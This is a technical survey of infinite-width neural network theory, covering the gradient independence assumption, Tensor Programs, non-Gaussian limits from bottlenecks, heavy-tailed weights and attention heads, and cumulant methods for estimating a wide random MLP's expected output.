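Training uses backpropagation, which computes derivatives backwards through the network. If a layer computes y = Wx in the forward pass, the backward pass multiplies by Wᵀ. The vector that Wᵀ multiplies contains the slopes φ'(y), so it depends on W.

Theorists usually ignore this dependence. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) uses the gradient independence assumption, which replaces Wᵀ with an independent copy in every backward-pass multiplication. The typical length of a gradient then follows from a simple recursion over the layers, and the paper found excellent agreement with simulations. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) proved that the assumption gives the right limits for standard architectures, except those with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its statistics over a batch of inputs. They are excluded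 because their gradient has singularities.

The conditioning formula shows when the assumption works. Take a network whose output is the sum of v_k φ(y_k) over the units of its last hidden layer. Its derivative with respect to x is Wᵀu with u_k = v_k φ'(y_k), so the coefficient of the forced part is the average over k of

v_k y_k φ'(y_k).

If the output weights v_k are independent of everything else and have mean zero and variance 1, this average is of order 1/√n. The forced part therefore vanishes as n grows, and replacing Wᵀ with an independent copy gives the same limit.

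*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives a general way to check the assumption, which is correct if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters and are not used anywhere else in the network. In a deeper network, W can interact with its transpose only along paths that pass through the output weights, and averaging over the signs of those weights cancels the interaction.

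Yang also gives an example where the check fails. Let x be the vector of ones, let φ(y) = y², and let the output be the average of the φ(y_k), so that the output weights are all 1 up to a factor 1/n. The coefficient is the average of 2y_k², which tends to 2, so each coordinate of the rescaled gradient has mean 2 and variance 4. The independence assumption gives the same variance but a mean of 0, so it underestimates the squared length of the gradient by half.

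The failure occurs even with ReLU, a common activation function. With an averaged output, the coefficient tends to the average of max(y, 0), which is 0.40. The squared coordinates of the gradient then average 0.66, while the independence assumption gives 0.50.

Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, bound the error of the assumption for finite residual networks with the same 1/√L scaling as in Hayou and Yang. They split each backward step into a forced and a fresh part, as above. At initialisation, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between a gradient coordinate and its counterpart under the assumption is at most C/n, where C does not depend on the depth.

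Training undermines the check because the first gradient step adds a multiple of the last hidden layer's activations to the output weights, which then depend on W. How much this matters depends on how far training moves the hidden layers. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) compared the assumption with an exact description of infinitely wide networks. The assumption worked very well near initialisation and when the hidden layers barely changed, but began to fail with longer training or larger changes.

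In the residual networks of Yao and colleagues, the coupling between W and its transpose persists at infinite width during training but weakens with depth. The coupling contributes a term of order 1/L² per layer, compared with 1/L from the ordinary effect of training, so its total over L layers vanishes as L grows. They also trained networks of width 128 on small photographs, once normally and once with a backward pass whose weights started as an independent copy and received the same updates. In the scaled residual networks, the two loss curves nearly coincided even at moderate depth. In plain deep networks the curves stayed apart, although those networks barely learned.

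### Many uses of one matrix

Tensor Programs is Yang's method for analyzing computations that use the same matrices any fixed number of times. A program starts from random vectors and Gaussian matrices. Each step either multiplies a vector by one of the matrices or its transpose, or applies a function coordinate by coordinate to one or more vectors. The forward and backward passes of most network architectures fit this form. In the infinite-width limit, each vector behaves as if its coordinates were independent draws of one random variable, and the variables for different vectors can be correlated.

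The proof is an induction over the multiplications.

1. Before the next multiplication by W, collect all earlier products that used W or Wᵀ. Each one is a linear constraint on the entries of W.

2. Condition W on these constraints. Since W is Gaussian, the result is a fixed matrix plus a fresh Gaussian matrix with projections on both sides. The projections remove only a fixed number of the n directions.

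3. Multiply by the next vector. The fixed matrix gives a weighted sum of earlier vectors, and the fresh matrix gives Gaussian noise.

4. The weights in this sum and the variance of the noise depend only on averages over the n coordinates of earlier vectors. By the induction hypothesis these averages converge to constants, so the new vector also has a limit of the required form.

The weights involve the inverse of a Gram matrix of earlier vectors, which could grow without bound if the vectors became linearly dependent only in the limit. Yang rules this out by proving that any linear relation between the limiting variables holds exactly between the vectors once n is large enough. The projections also make the coordinates of the noise slightly correlated, so the proof requires a law of large numbers for weakly correlated Gaussians.

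Two rules give the limit of Wu without the conditioning. The limit is the sum of a Gaussian part and a correction. The Gaussian parts of Wu and Wu' have covariance equal to the average of u_i u'_i over the coordinates, just as if Wᵀ had not been used. The correction has one term for each earlier product Wᵀv used to compute u. This term is v times the average derivative of u's coordinates with respect to the Gaussian part of Wᵀv. The same rules hold with W and Wᵀ exchanged.

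In the opening example, y = Wx has no correction because Wᵀ has not appeared yet. The Gaussian part of Wᵀy is g, with variance 1. Since y = Wx, the derivative of y with respect to the Gaussian part of Wx is 1, so the correction to Wᵀy is x. Adding the Gaussian part and the correction gives x + g again.

Multiplying by W once more gives W(x + g). The vector x + g has mean square 2 and an average product of 1 with x, so the Gaussian part of W(x + g) has variance 2 and covariance 1 with y. The Gaussian part is therefore y plus a new independent standard Gaussian g'. The derivative of x + g with respect to g is 1, so the correction adds another y.

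| Vector | Limit of a coordinate | Mean square | Mean square with independent matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wx | y | 1 | 1 |
| WᵀWx | x + g | 2 | 1 |
| WWᵀWx | 2y + g' | 5 | 1 |
| WᵀWWᵀWx | 2x + 3g + g'' | 14 | 1 |

The numbers 1, 2, 5 and 14 are the first four moments of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Yang proves by doing this calculation for every power.

The correction was already known from algorithms that recover a signal from a noisy measurement. Some of these algorithms multiply alternately by W and Wᵀ and subtract the forced part at every step, so that only Gaussian noise remains. This subtraction is called the Onsager correction. The induction follows Bayati and Montanari's proof for such algorithms.

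The method also justifies treating the weights and the slopes of the activation functions as free when calculating the singular values of a network's derivative. Yang proves this only for Gaussian weights, but for nearly all architectures and for activation functions with bounded slopes, including ReLU, which Pastur and Slavin's theorem excludes. An extension of the method covers attention.

### Recurrent and equilibrium networks

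A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates its state with the same matrix at every step:

s_t = φ(W s_(t−1) + Uξ_t + b),

where ξ_t is the input at step t. Its forward pass reuses W without the transpose, so the sums before φ are still jointly Gaussian in the limit. With a separate matrix at each step, the contributions of those matrices at different steps would be independent. With a shared matrix, they are correlated.

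For example, suppose a recurrent ReLU network has no inputs or biases, the entries of W have variance 2/n, and the starting state is random with mean zero and mean square 1/2. In the limit, the sums at the first and second steps are independent, but those at the second and third steps have correlation 1/π, about 0.32, as they would for two orthogonal inputs to a ReLU layer. This correlation affects an output that averages over time, but not one that uses only the last state. The backward pass has the same structure. If the output weights pass Yang's check, one can replace Wᵀ with an independent copy, as long as every step uses the same copy.

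*Wide Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Gao, Huo and colleagues, 2023) studies deep equilibrium models, which repeatedly apply one layer with the same weights and the same input until the state stops changing. For any fixed number of iterations, the output converges to the same Gaussian process whether the iterations share one matrix or use independent ones.

Gao and colleagues also prove that the limits in width and depth commute if the entries of W have variance below 1/(8n). The largest singular value of W is then below about 0.71 for large n. If the slope of φ is at most 1, each iteration changes the state by at most 0.71 times as much as the one before. After 20 iterations, the changes are at most about a thousandth of their initial size, so further depth has almost no effect.

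Without such shrinkage, sharing a matrix makes the length of the state less predictable at great depth. The state of a linear recurrent network without inputs is Wᴸx after L steps. If each step used an independent matrix instead, the logarithm of the state's length would fluctuate by order √L at a fixed width. With a shared matrix, the largest absolute eigenvalue of W determines the growth rate, and its deviation from 1 has the same effect at every step. Differences in the logarithm between random draws of W therefore grow in proportion to L.

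### Telling XXᵀ from a Gaussian matrix

Reusing a matrix also changes how large a block of the product can be before its entries stop being approximately jointly Gaussian. Let X be a p-by-n matrix of independent standard Gaussians. Then XXᵀ is a Wishart matrix, the unnormalised covariance matrix of a Gaussian sample. Once n is subtracted from each diagonal entry and the result is divided by √n, the natural comparison is with a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent, with variance 2 on the diagonal and 1 above it.

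The total variation distance between the normalized Wishart distribution and the GOE tends to 0 if n is much larger than p³ and to 1 if n is much smaller. Rácz and Richey (2016), in *A smooth transition from Wishart to GOE*, credit this threshold to Bubeck, Ding, Eldan and Rácz and, independently, to Jiang and Li. For a p-by-p product of two independent matrices, the threshold is only p².

The difference comes from triangles, which are products of three entries such as those in positions (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). In XXᵀ, each of rows 1, 2 and 3 of X enters two of these entries, so every weight can pair with itself, and the product of the three rescaled entries averages 1/√n. In a product of two independent matrices, row 2 of the left factor is independent of column 2 of the right factor, so the average is zero. The smallest informative pattern in that case is the rectangle, whose average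 is only 1/n.

There are about p³/6 triangles, and for a symmetric Gaussian matrix their products are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum over all triangles therefore differs between the two cases by about

d = √(p³/(6n))

standard deviations. Two Gaussians with equal variances whose means are d standard deviations apart have total variation distance 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t. This is exactly the limit that Rácz and Richey prove for the two matrices when n is proportional to p³. In that limit, no test can do better than counting triangles.

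For a 100-by-100 matrix, this formula and the rectangle count from the previous section give:

| Width n | Distance for XXᵀ | Estimated distance for two independent factors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

Rácz and Richey derive their limit by taking the explicit densities of both matrices and expanding the logarithm of the density ratio in the eigenvalues. Meyer (2026), in *A non-asymptotic bound on the TV distance between a Wishart matrix*, uses a similar expansion to bound the distance at finite sizes by a constant times √(p³/n). The distance given by the limit formula shrinks at the same rate when n is large, with a constant of about 0.16. Bubeck and Ganguly found the same threshold, up to logarithmic factors, for sufficiently smooth non-Gaussian weight distributions.

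When only part of XXᵀ is visible, the threshold depends on which entries are hidden. Brennan and colleagues show that hiding a random half of the entries leaves the threshold at order p³, because about an eighth of the triangles remain. Splitting the rows of X into two equal groups and hiding all inner products within each group also leaves about half the entries, but no triangles remain, and the threshold falls to order p².

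## When does the limit stay non-Gaussian however wide the network is?

As a network widens, the random variance V approaches a constant because it averages over more and more hidden units. If a few terms dominate that average, V can stay random at infinite width, and the outputs do not become Gaussian. This happens in very deep networks when depth grows in proportion to width. At fixed depth, the causes are a layer that stays narrow, weights with infinite variance, and attention.

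### A layer that stays narrow

In a product of Gaussian matrices, V has one independent factor per hidden layer. If one hidden layer keeps k units while all the others grow, the wide layers' factors tend to 1, but the narrow layer's factor stays random. In the limit, an entry therefore has the same distribution as in a product of two Gaussian matrices with hidden width k, with excess kurtosis 6/k.

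If one hidden layer keeps a fixed width of k = 2 while the others widen, each entry of the matrix product converges to a Laplace distribution, not a Gaussian. In this limit, an entry lies more than five standard deviations from zero about once in 1,200 draws, roughly 1,500 times as often as a Gaussian variable would.

If the narrow layer has a wide layer on each side, non-Gaussian weights lead to the same limit as Gaussian ones. Each of the k units sums over a wide layer, so their values converge to independent standard Gaussians h_1, ..., h_k. Given these values, the mean square of the next layer's units converges to (h_1² + ... + h_k²)/k by the law of large numbers, whatever the weight distribution. Without the wide layers, the weight distribution matters. For example, in a two-factor product with k = 2 and random signs as weights, every entry is −√2, 0 or √2.

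Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, proved the corresponding result for networks with activation functions. The part of the network before the narrow layer, or bottleneck, converges to one Gaussian process, and the part after it converges to another. The whole network converges to the second process applied to the output of the first. Because the second part receives random inputs that change with the width, the proof requires convergence that is uniform over inputs, not just convergence at each fixed input.

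Different outputs of such a network are uncorrelated but dependent, because they share the same V. For a ReLU network without biases, Agrawal and colleagues' formula for the correlation between the squares of two outputs reduces to 5/(2k + 15), which is 0.16 for k = 8 and 0.035 for k = 64. Wide layers after the bottleneck do not weaken this dependence, because each only multiplies V by a constant. With biases, each layer also adds a constant to V, and the dependence fades with depth unless the weights amplify the signal enough to outweigh the biases.

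A bottleneck can also preserve information about the input. After very many infinitely wide ReLU layers, the outputs for two inputs differ only by a positive factor. In a network without biases or a bottleneck, this factor is the ratio of the inputs' lengths. With a bottleneck before those layers, it is the ratio of two random lengths, whose joint distribution still depends on the angle between the inputs. On three small data sets, Agrawal and colleagues found that the data were most probable under random networks with finite bottlenecks, of widths 8, 64 and 1,024. They also proved that widening a single bottleneck restores the ordinary Gaussian limit, because V then averages over more units.

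### The query–key product of an attention head

The product of an attention head's query and key matrices often has an inner dimension of 64, regardless of the network's width. With Gaussian weights, each entry of the product has an excess kurtosis of 6/64, or about 0.094. By the earlier estimate, the total variation distance between the entry's distribution and a Gaussian is about 0.005, so single entries are nearly Gaussian.

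The whole matrix is not close to Gaussian. If the vectors have 4,096 components, the product has 16.8 million entries but depends on only about 524,000 weights, and its rank is at most 64. Every 65-by-65 block therefore has determinant zero, whereas a block of independent Gaussians has a nonzero determinant with probability 1, so the total variation distance between the two is exactly 1. Even an 8-by-8 block is noticeably different. Counting rectangles, as for large blocks of wide products, would correctly identify whether it came from the product or from independent Gaussians about 60 per cent of the time.

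The singular values differ just as clearly. When the product is scaled so that its entries have variance 1, it has 64 singular values around 512, and the other 4,032 are zero. A Gaussian matrix of the same size and variance has 4,096 singular values spread between 0 and about 128. At initialisation, the head therefore uses only 64 directions of the vectors it compares. The Gaussian limit for low-rank weights does not apply here, because it requires the rank to grow with the width.

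### Weights with infinite variance

Suppose that a weight w exceeds t in absolute value with probability t^(−α), for t above 1. The variance is infinite if α is at most 2. Among n such weights, the expected number above s n^(1/α) is

n (s n^(1/α))^(−α) = s^(−α),

which does not depend on n. The largest weight is therefore of order n^(1/α). For α = 1.5 and a million weights, this is 10,000, while the square root of n is only 1,000. When α is below 2, the sum of the weights, if they are symmetric, is also of order n^(1/α), so a few terms supply a fixed share of it at any width.

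The sum of the fourth powers of the weights, divided by the square of the sum of their squares, measures this concentration. It equals 1/m for m terms of equal size. For Gaussian weights it is about 3/n, which vanishes as n grows. For α below 2 its average tends to 1 − α/2, so for α = 1.5 the sum is about as concentrated as a sum of four equal terms.

The limits of such sums are stable distributions. A symmetric stable variable with index α and scale σ has the characteristic function

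e^(−|σt|^α), with 0 < α ≤ 2.

These distributions are called stable because the sum of n independent copies, divided by n^(1/α), has the same characteristic function as a single copy. Index 2 gives a Gaussian with variance 2σ², and index 1 gives the Cauchy distribution. For index α below 2, the moments of order α and above are infinite. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) restates a generalised central limit theorem, by which the symmetric stable distributions with index below 2 are exactly the heavy-tailed limits of rescaled sums of independent symmetric terms with power-law tails.

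Weights with infinite variance can still have a Gaussian limit. Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom has α = 2, and its variance diverges only logarithmically. A sum of n such weights, divided by √(n log n) instead of √n, converges to a standard Gaussian.

### Stable limits of networks and matrix products

Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, gave all weights stable distributions with the same index α and divided the weights by n^(1/α). Given the previous layer, each unit's sum is then exactly stable. The α-th power of its scale is, up to constants, the average of |φ(z_k)|^α over the previous layer, and this average corresponds to V. If |φ(z_k)|^α has a finite mean, the average converges to a constant as the width grows, and the units of the next layer become independent stable variables. The theorem covers any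 fixed depth with all widths growing together. It requires |φ(u)| to grow no faster than a power of |u| with exponent below 1, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU and the identity.

The weights need not be exactly stable. In *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved the same kind of limit for any symmetric weights with power-law tails, provided the activation function is bounded and continuous. The index may differ between layers, and some layers may have weights of finite variance. Each layer's weights determine the index of its sums.

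A matrix product has no bounded activation function to limit large values, so its hidden units have the same tail exponent α as the weights. |z_k|^α therefore has an infinite mean, and its average over a layer of width n grows like log n. Divided by log n, this average tends to a constant, but slowly, with relative fluctuations of order 1/log n, which is 0.14 at width 1,000 and 0.07 at width one million.

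The extra logarithm also appears in the tail of a single term. If |a| and |b| are independent and each exceeds t with probability t^(−α), their product exceeds t with probability t^(−α)(1 + α log t). A sum of n such products must therefore be divided by (n log n)^(1/α) instead of n^(1/α). *Infinitely wide limits for deep Stable neural networks* (Bordino, Favaro and Fortini, 2023) proves that this correction gives a stable limit for activation functions that grow linearly, including ReLU and the identity, when the widths go to infinity one at a time. Functions that grow faster change the index of the limit. For φ(u) = u³, a hidden unit's output has tail exponent α/3, so the next layer's sums have index α/3.

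If only one of two matrices has heavy-tailed weights, the entries of the product stay dependent. Suppose W_1 is heavy-tailed and W_2 is Gaussian. Given W_1, the entries in column j are independent Gaussians with variance proportional to b_1j² + ... + b_nj². A few large weights dominate this sum, so it remains random after any rescaling, and all entries in the column share it. For two factors with α below 2, the cases are:

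| Heavy-tailed matrix | Divisor of the sum over n units | Limit of a fixed set of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | √n | Independent Gaussians |
| W_1 only | n^(1/α) | Stable, dependent within a column |
| W_2 only | n^(1/α) | Stable, dependent within a row |
| Both, with the same α | (n log n)^(1/α) | Independent stable variables |

Standard initialisations have finite variance, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that heavy-tailed ones are uncommon. Interest in heavy-tailed weights goes back to Neal, who observed that every unit's contribution to an output vanishes in a wide Gaussian network, whereas with stable weights some units keep a sizeable influence and can represent hidden features. Heavy-tailed weights are also used to reconstruct images with sharp edges, and *Wide stable neural networks* cites earlier work on this.

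### Units with random variances

V can also stay random when the weights' overall variance is finite. *Deep neural networks with dependent weights* gives unit j of a hidden layer a random variance λ_j, and each of its outgoing weights is √λ_j times an independent Gaussian. The λ_j are independent, and their sum converges in distribution as the layer widens.

In a two-factor product with a Gaussian W_1, V is the sum of λ_j b_j² over the hidden units, where the b_j are standard Gaussians. Given the λ_j, V has variance 2(λ_1² + ... + λ_n²), which is at most twice the largest λ_j times the sum of the λ_j. If the largest λ_j tends to zero, so does this variance, and V converges to the constant limit of that sum. If the largest λ_j does not tend to zero, V stays random and the limit is a mixture. The same criterion applies to networks with activation functions.

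The paper compares several choices for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. For an input whose squared components average 1, they lead to these limits:

| Distribution of λ_j | Limit of V | Limit of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2/n | 1 | Gaussian |
| Inverse gamma with shape 2 and mean 2/n | 1 | Gaussian |
| 1 with probability 2/n, otherwise 0 | Sum of a Poisson number (mean 1) of squared standard Gaussians | Zero in 37% of networks, excess kurtosis 9 |
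| Beta with parameters 1/n and 1/2 | One squared standard Gaussian | Product of two independent standard Gaussians, excess kurtosis 6 |
| π²U²/n², where U is the absolute value of a Cauchy variable | Random, with infinite mean | Cauchy |

In the first four rows, the λ_j add up to 2 on average, at least in the limit, so the output variance does not distinguish them. The beta distribution gives the same limit as a matrix product with a single hidden unit in one layer, even though infinitely many units remain active.

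With several hidden layers and no biases, each layer multiplies V by a new independent factor. For the units that are on with probability 2/n, the excess kurtosis is 9 with one hidden layer and 45 with two, even at infinite width. In all three mixture cases, one can remove a fixed proportion of the units, those with the smallest λ_j, and the change in the output tends to zero. If the variances were equal, removing half the units would remove half of the output's variance.

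### Why attention outputs are mixtures

Consider one attention head and a text of s tokens (words or parts of words), each with a vector x_i of n components. The score of token j for token i is

p_ij = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j)/√n,

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, with entries of variance 1/n. The softmax function turns the scores in row i into positive weights A_i1, ..., A_is that add up to 1, with A_ij proportional to e^(p_ij). The output for token i is the weighted sum of the vectors W_O W_V x_j, where W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices.

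Each score is a sum of n mean-zero terms divided by √n, like an entry of a matrix product, so it becomes Gaussian as n grows but does not become constant. The proof in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) averages over W_Q and W_K separately, which gives p_ij and p_i'j' the covariance K(x_i, x_i') K(x_j, x_j'), where K(x, y) is the limit of x·y/n.

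All n components of the output for token i use the same s weights. Making the vectors longer adds components but no new scores, so the randomness in the scores does not average out. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is why the standard proofs fail. The theorem for exchangeable terms requires different components to behave as if independent, and the conditioning arguments require the components' covariance to converge to a fixed value.

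Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-width limit of a single attention layer*, derived the limit for the standard scaling and any fixed number of heads. The scores converge to Gaussians that are independent of the limits of the value vectors. Given the scores, the outputs are Gaussian, with variance

V = the sum over j and j' of A_ij A_ij' K(x_j, x_j'),

if W_V and W_O also have entries of variance 1/n. Without fixing the scores, the outputs are a Gaussian mixture. The proof first shows that the scores converge and then that the outputs converge given the scores.

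### A two-token example

As before, the fourth moment of an output is 3E[V²]. Its variance, E[V], is no longer 1, so the excess kurtosis is

3E[V²]/E[V]² − 3 = 3 Var(V)/E[V]².

Take two tokens with K(x_1, x_1) = K(x_2, x_2) = 1 and K(x_1, x_2) = 0. The scores p_11 and p_12 are then independent standard Gaussians in the limit, and their difference D has variance 2. The first token's weight on itself is A = 1/(1 + e^(−D)), so

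V = A² + (1 − A)² = [1 + tanh²(D/2)]/2.

Numerical integration gives E[V] = 0.637 and Var(V) = 0.0162. The excess kurtosis is therefore 0.12, the same as for a two-factor matrix product of width 50, but here it remains at infinite width.

The departure from a Gaussian is small because V can only vary between 1/2 and 1. The limiting distribution, which Sakai and colleagues call heavy-tailed, has heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance. These tails still decay like Gaussian tails, because softmax weights cannot make V larger than the largest K(x_j, x_j), and they are much lighter than those of non-Gaussian stable distributions.

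Correlation between tokens brings the limit closer to a Gaussian. If K(x_1, x_2) = 0.5, both the scores and the vectors that the head averages are more alike, and the excess kurtosis falls to 0.010. The excess kurtosis is also small for very long texts, because V averages over the tokens. For s uncorrelated tokens, an expansion for large s gives about 105/s, or 0.01 for 10,000 tokens.

### Two ways to restore a Gaussian limit

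With H heads, each head has its own scores. If we add their outputs and divide by √H, V becomes an average of H independent copies, and the excess kurtosis is H times smaller. In the two-token example, eight heads reduce it from 0.12 to 0.015. Hron and colleagues proved that the outputs converge to a Gaussian process when the number of heads grows along with the width. In their simulations with a width of 1,000, the output was visibly non-Gaussian with one head and close to Gaussian with 100.

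This limit averages over the heads' random attention patterns, so it loses the dependence that shared scores create between outputs. Sakai and colleagues object that practical models have at most about 128 heads, far fewer than the number of components in the vectors. The objection matters most when the number of heads, H, is small, because the error for a single output shrinks like 1/H regardless of how many components the vectors have.

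The limiting covariance is also hard to compute, because the average of A_ij A_i'j' over Gaussian scores has no closed form. Hron and colleagues therefore replaced softmax with the identity in their kernels for this scaling. With one head and s uncorrelated tokens, V is then the sum of s squared standard Gaussians, and the excess kurtosis is 6/s. The number of tokens acts as a fixed inner dimension, so two tokens give the Laplace distribution again.

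The other approach, which Yang proposed in *Tensor Programs I* (2019), is to divide the scores by n instead of √n. Their standard deviation is then of order 1/√n, so they tend to zero and every softmax weight tends to 1/s. V becomes constant and the limit is Gaussian, even for one head. But the head can no longer select among tokens, because it weights them all equally and gives every token the same output.

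Using the same matrix for queries and keys avoids this. The scores then tend to K(x_i, x_j), and each token gives more weight to tokens similar to itself. (With the usual division by √n, a token's score with itself would grow like √n.) The attention weights are still not random, which limits what the layer can do. Hron and colleagues proved that no fixed weights can reproduce the covariance of a convolutional layer for all inputs. The covariance between two positions in a convolutional layer pairs neighbours that lie in the same relative direction from each position. Random attention weights can reproduce this pairing because they can be correlated across positions, which fixed weights cannot be.

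*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* also divides the scores by n, so its convergence rates do not apply to attention with the standard scaling.

### Simulations of finite attention layers

Sakai and colleagues tested their limit with four tokens whose vectors are uncorrelated in the limit, drawing 50,000 samples for each distribution. With two heads, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distribution and the predicted mixture, averaged over ten trials, fell steadily as the width grew from 16 to 64, 256 and 1,024. At width 256, scores divided by √n had the predicted spread, while scores divided by n were concentrated near zero. The output histograms at this width also matched the predicted distribution for both 1 and 256 heads.

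They also simulated heads of dimension 64, as in the original transformer, with 1, 4 and 16 heads and vectors of 64, 256 and 1,024 components. The densities again closely followed the theory, although the theorem assumes that the head dimension grows with the number of components.

If the head dimension stays at 64, a small discrepancy remains even for infinitely long vectors. The product of W_O and W_V then has a fixed inner dimension of 64, which multiplies V by another random factor with variance 2/64. In the two-token example with one head, treating the scores as exactly Gaussian, this raises the excess kurtosis from 0.12 to

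3[(1 + 0.12/3)(1 + 2/64) − 1] = 0.22.

The narrow value–output product therefore contributes almost as much as the random scores. Both contributions shrink as heads are added. With 16 heads they total about 0.014, which would be hard to see in a density plot.

The theorem covers a single attention layer. In a second layer, the covariance of the incoming vectors would depend on the first layer's random scores. Sakai and colleagues describe extending the theorem to several layers as challenging.

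## What does the limit say about one particular network, before and after training?

The Gaussian limits so far apply to a fixed input and random weights. When a single network runs on many inputs, the weights are fixed and the input is random.

### Random weights or random inputs

If a linear network has fixed weights and receives Gaussian inputs, its output is exactly Gaussian at any width and depth. Let M be the product of the weight matrices and x a vector of n independent standard Gaussians. Since M is fixed, Mx is jointly Gaussian with covariance MMᵀ. For 100 Gaussian factors of width 100, the excess kurtosis of an output is 18 when the weights are random and the input is fixed, but zero when the weights are fixed and the input is random.

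The randomness that made V fluctuate now makes networks differ from one another. After division by √n, the variance of an output over inputs averages 1 across networks, but it is only about 0.37 in a typical network with 100 factors of width 100. The outputs of one network are also correlated, by about √(L/n) when L/n is small. For three square factors, the variance of the output vector ranges from nearly 0 in some directions to about 9.5 in others.

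With activation functions, the output over random inputs need not be Gaussian, even in a very wide network. Suppose the input is a single Gaussian number x and the network uses ReLU without biases. Its output f(x) is then x f(1) for positive x and |x| f(−1) for negative x. Both f(1) and f(−1) become Gaussian over random weights as the width grows. But when the weights are fixed and only the input is random, the output consists of two half-Gaussians, usually with different spreads, and is Gaussian only if f(−1) = −f(1).

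If the input has as many components as the layers have units, the correlations between the sums of different units are only of order 1/√n. Later sums then combine many weakly dependent terms, and in a wide random network they are close to Gaussian over inputs too.

ReLU also gives each network a nonzero average output over random inputs. If x and y are independent random inputs, the average of f(x)f(y) is the square of this average output. Two random inputs with many components are nearly orthogonal, so the kernel for orthogonal inputs gives the mean of this square over random weights. That mean is 32 per cent of the output's total mean square with one hidden layer, 68 per cent with four and 83 per cent with eight.

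The infinite-width limit therefore predicts how widely the average output varies between networks, but not its value for a particular network. The best estimate from the limit alone is zero. With four hidden layers, running the network once on a random input gives an estimate with about half the mean squared error of estimating zero.

### Carrying cumulants through a fixed network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compute a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the kind of plain layered network considered here. They track the cumulants of each layer's units over random inputs, up to some order K. Nica and Ortmann's cumulant formulas instead average over random weights.

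For K = 2, the method has four steps.

1. Start with the mean vector and covariance matrix of the input, which are zero and the identity.

2. At a weight matrix W, replace the mean μ by Wμ and the covariance Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.

3. At an activation function φ, treat the units' sums as jointly Gaussian. Compute the mean and variance of each unit's output from one-dimensional integrals. Multiply the covariance between two different units by the average slope of φ at each of them.

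4. Repeat until the last layer, and return its mean.

For ReLU, the integrals have simple formulas. If a unit's sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σp(μ/σ) and its average slope is Φ(μ/σ). Here p is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t. The estimate is exact with one hidden layer, because the sums that enter ReLU are exactly Gaussian, but errors begin in the second hidden layer.

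Higher orders correct these errors by tracking third and higher cumulants. Each cumulant of a weight matrix's outputs is a weighted sum of cumulants of its inputs. For an activation function φ, Wu and colleagues expand φ in Hermite polynomials and sum over the ways cumulants can connect the units involved.

Step 3 treats variances differently from covariances because the expansion in Hermite polynomials works well only for different units. For two standard Gaussian sums with covariance c, the covariance after ReLU is

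c/4 + c²/(4π) + ...

For two different units at width 256, c is typically about 0.06, and the second term is about 2 per cent of the first. When a unit is paired with itself, c = 1, and the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the true 0.34. This error does not shrink with width, so the algorithm handles powers of a single unit's output separately. For odd K, it also tracks one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the algorithm's error stopped falling as the networks widened.

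The version that takes the least compute, K = 1, tracks the means and a single average variance, and treats the units as uncorrelated. AIcrowd's *problem setup*, a guide to a contest on this estimation problem, explains that correlations accumulate from layer to layer, so this assumption becomes less accurate with depth.

### The cost compared with sampling

The standard alternative is to run the network on N random inputs and average the outputs. The mean squared error is exactly 1/N times the variance of one run, whatever the width or depth. At fixed depth, each run takes on the order of n² operations.

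Using cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order n^(−K) and takes on the order of n^(K+1) operations with the basic algorithm. Sampling needs n^K runs to reach the same error, or n^(K+2) operations in total, which is n times as many.

For a target between two of these error levels, the algorithm must go to the next order, which can eliminate its advantage over sampling. The first theorem of Wu and colleagues therefore guarantees only that the basic algorithm matches sampling, reaching a mean squared error of order ε² in O(n²/ε²) operations.

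A more compact representation of the cumulants restores the advantage. There are n^K cumulants of order K, but for K ≥ 3 they have a factorised form of size n^(K−1), which the algorithm can preserve from layer to layer. The cost falls to

O(n/ε²),

a factor of n below sampling, as long as ε² is at most of order 1/n². Both theorems assume Gaussian weights, a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, although Wu and colleagues expect them to extend to others. The guarantees concern the average error over random networks, so an unusual network can have a much larger error.

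The main comparison with sampling used ReLU networks of width 256. To measure the errors, Wu and colleagues estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs per network. With four hidden layers, the factorised algorithms' mean squared error was about 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's for the same number of operations, and in some cases more than 100 times lower. With two hidden layers, it was around 1,000 times lower. With eight, sampling was better than the fourth-order method. Replacing the random inputs with a more evenly spread set improved sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

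These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new algorithms often run slower than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that is 1 if a unit's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its average is a probability. An estimate from 5,695 samples is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,695. Using a similar number of operations, the third-order method had a relative error below 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times smaller.

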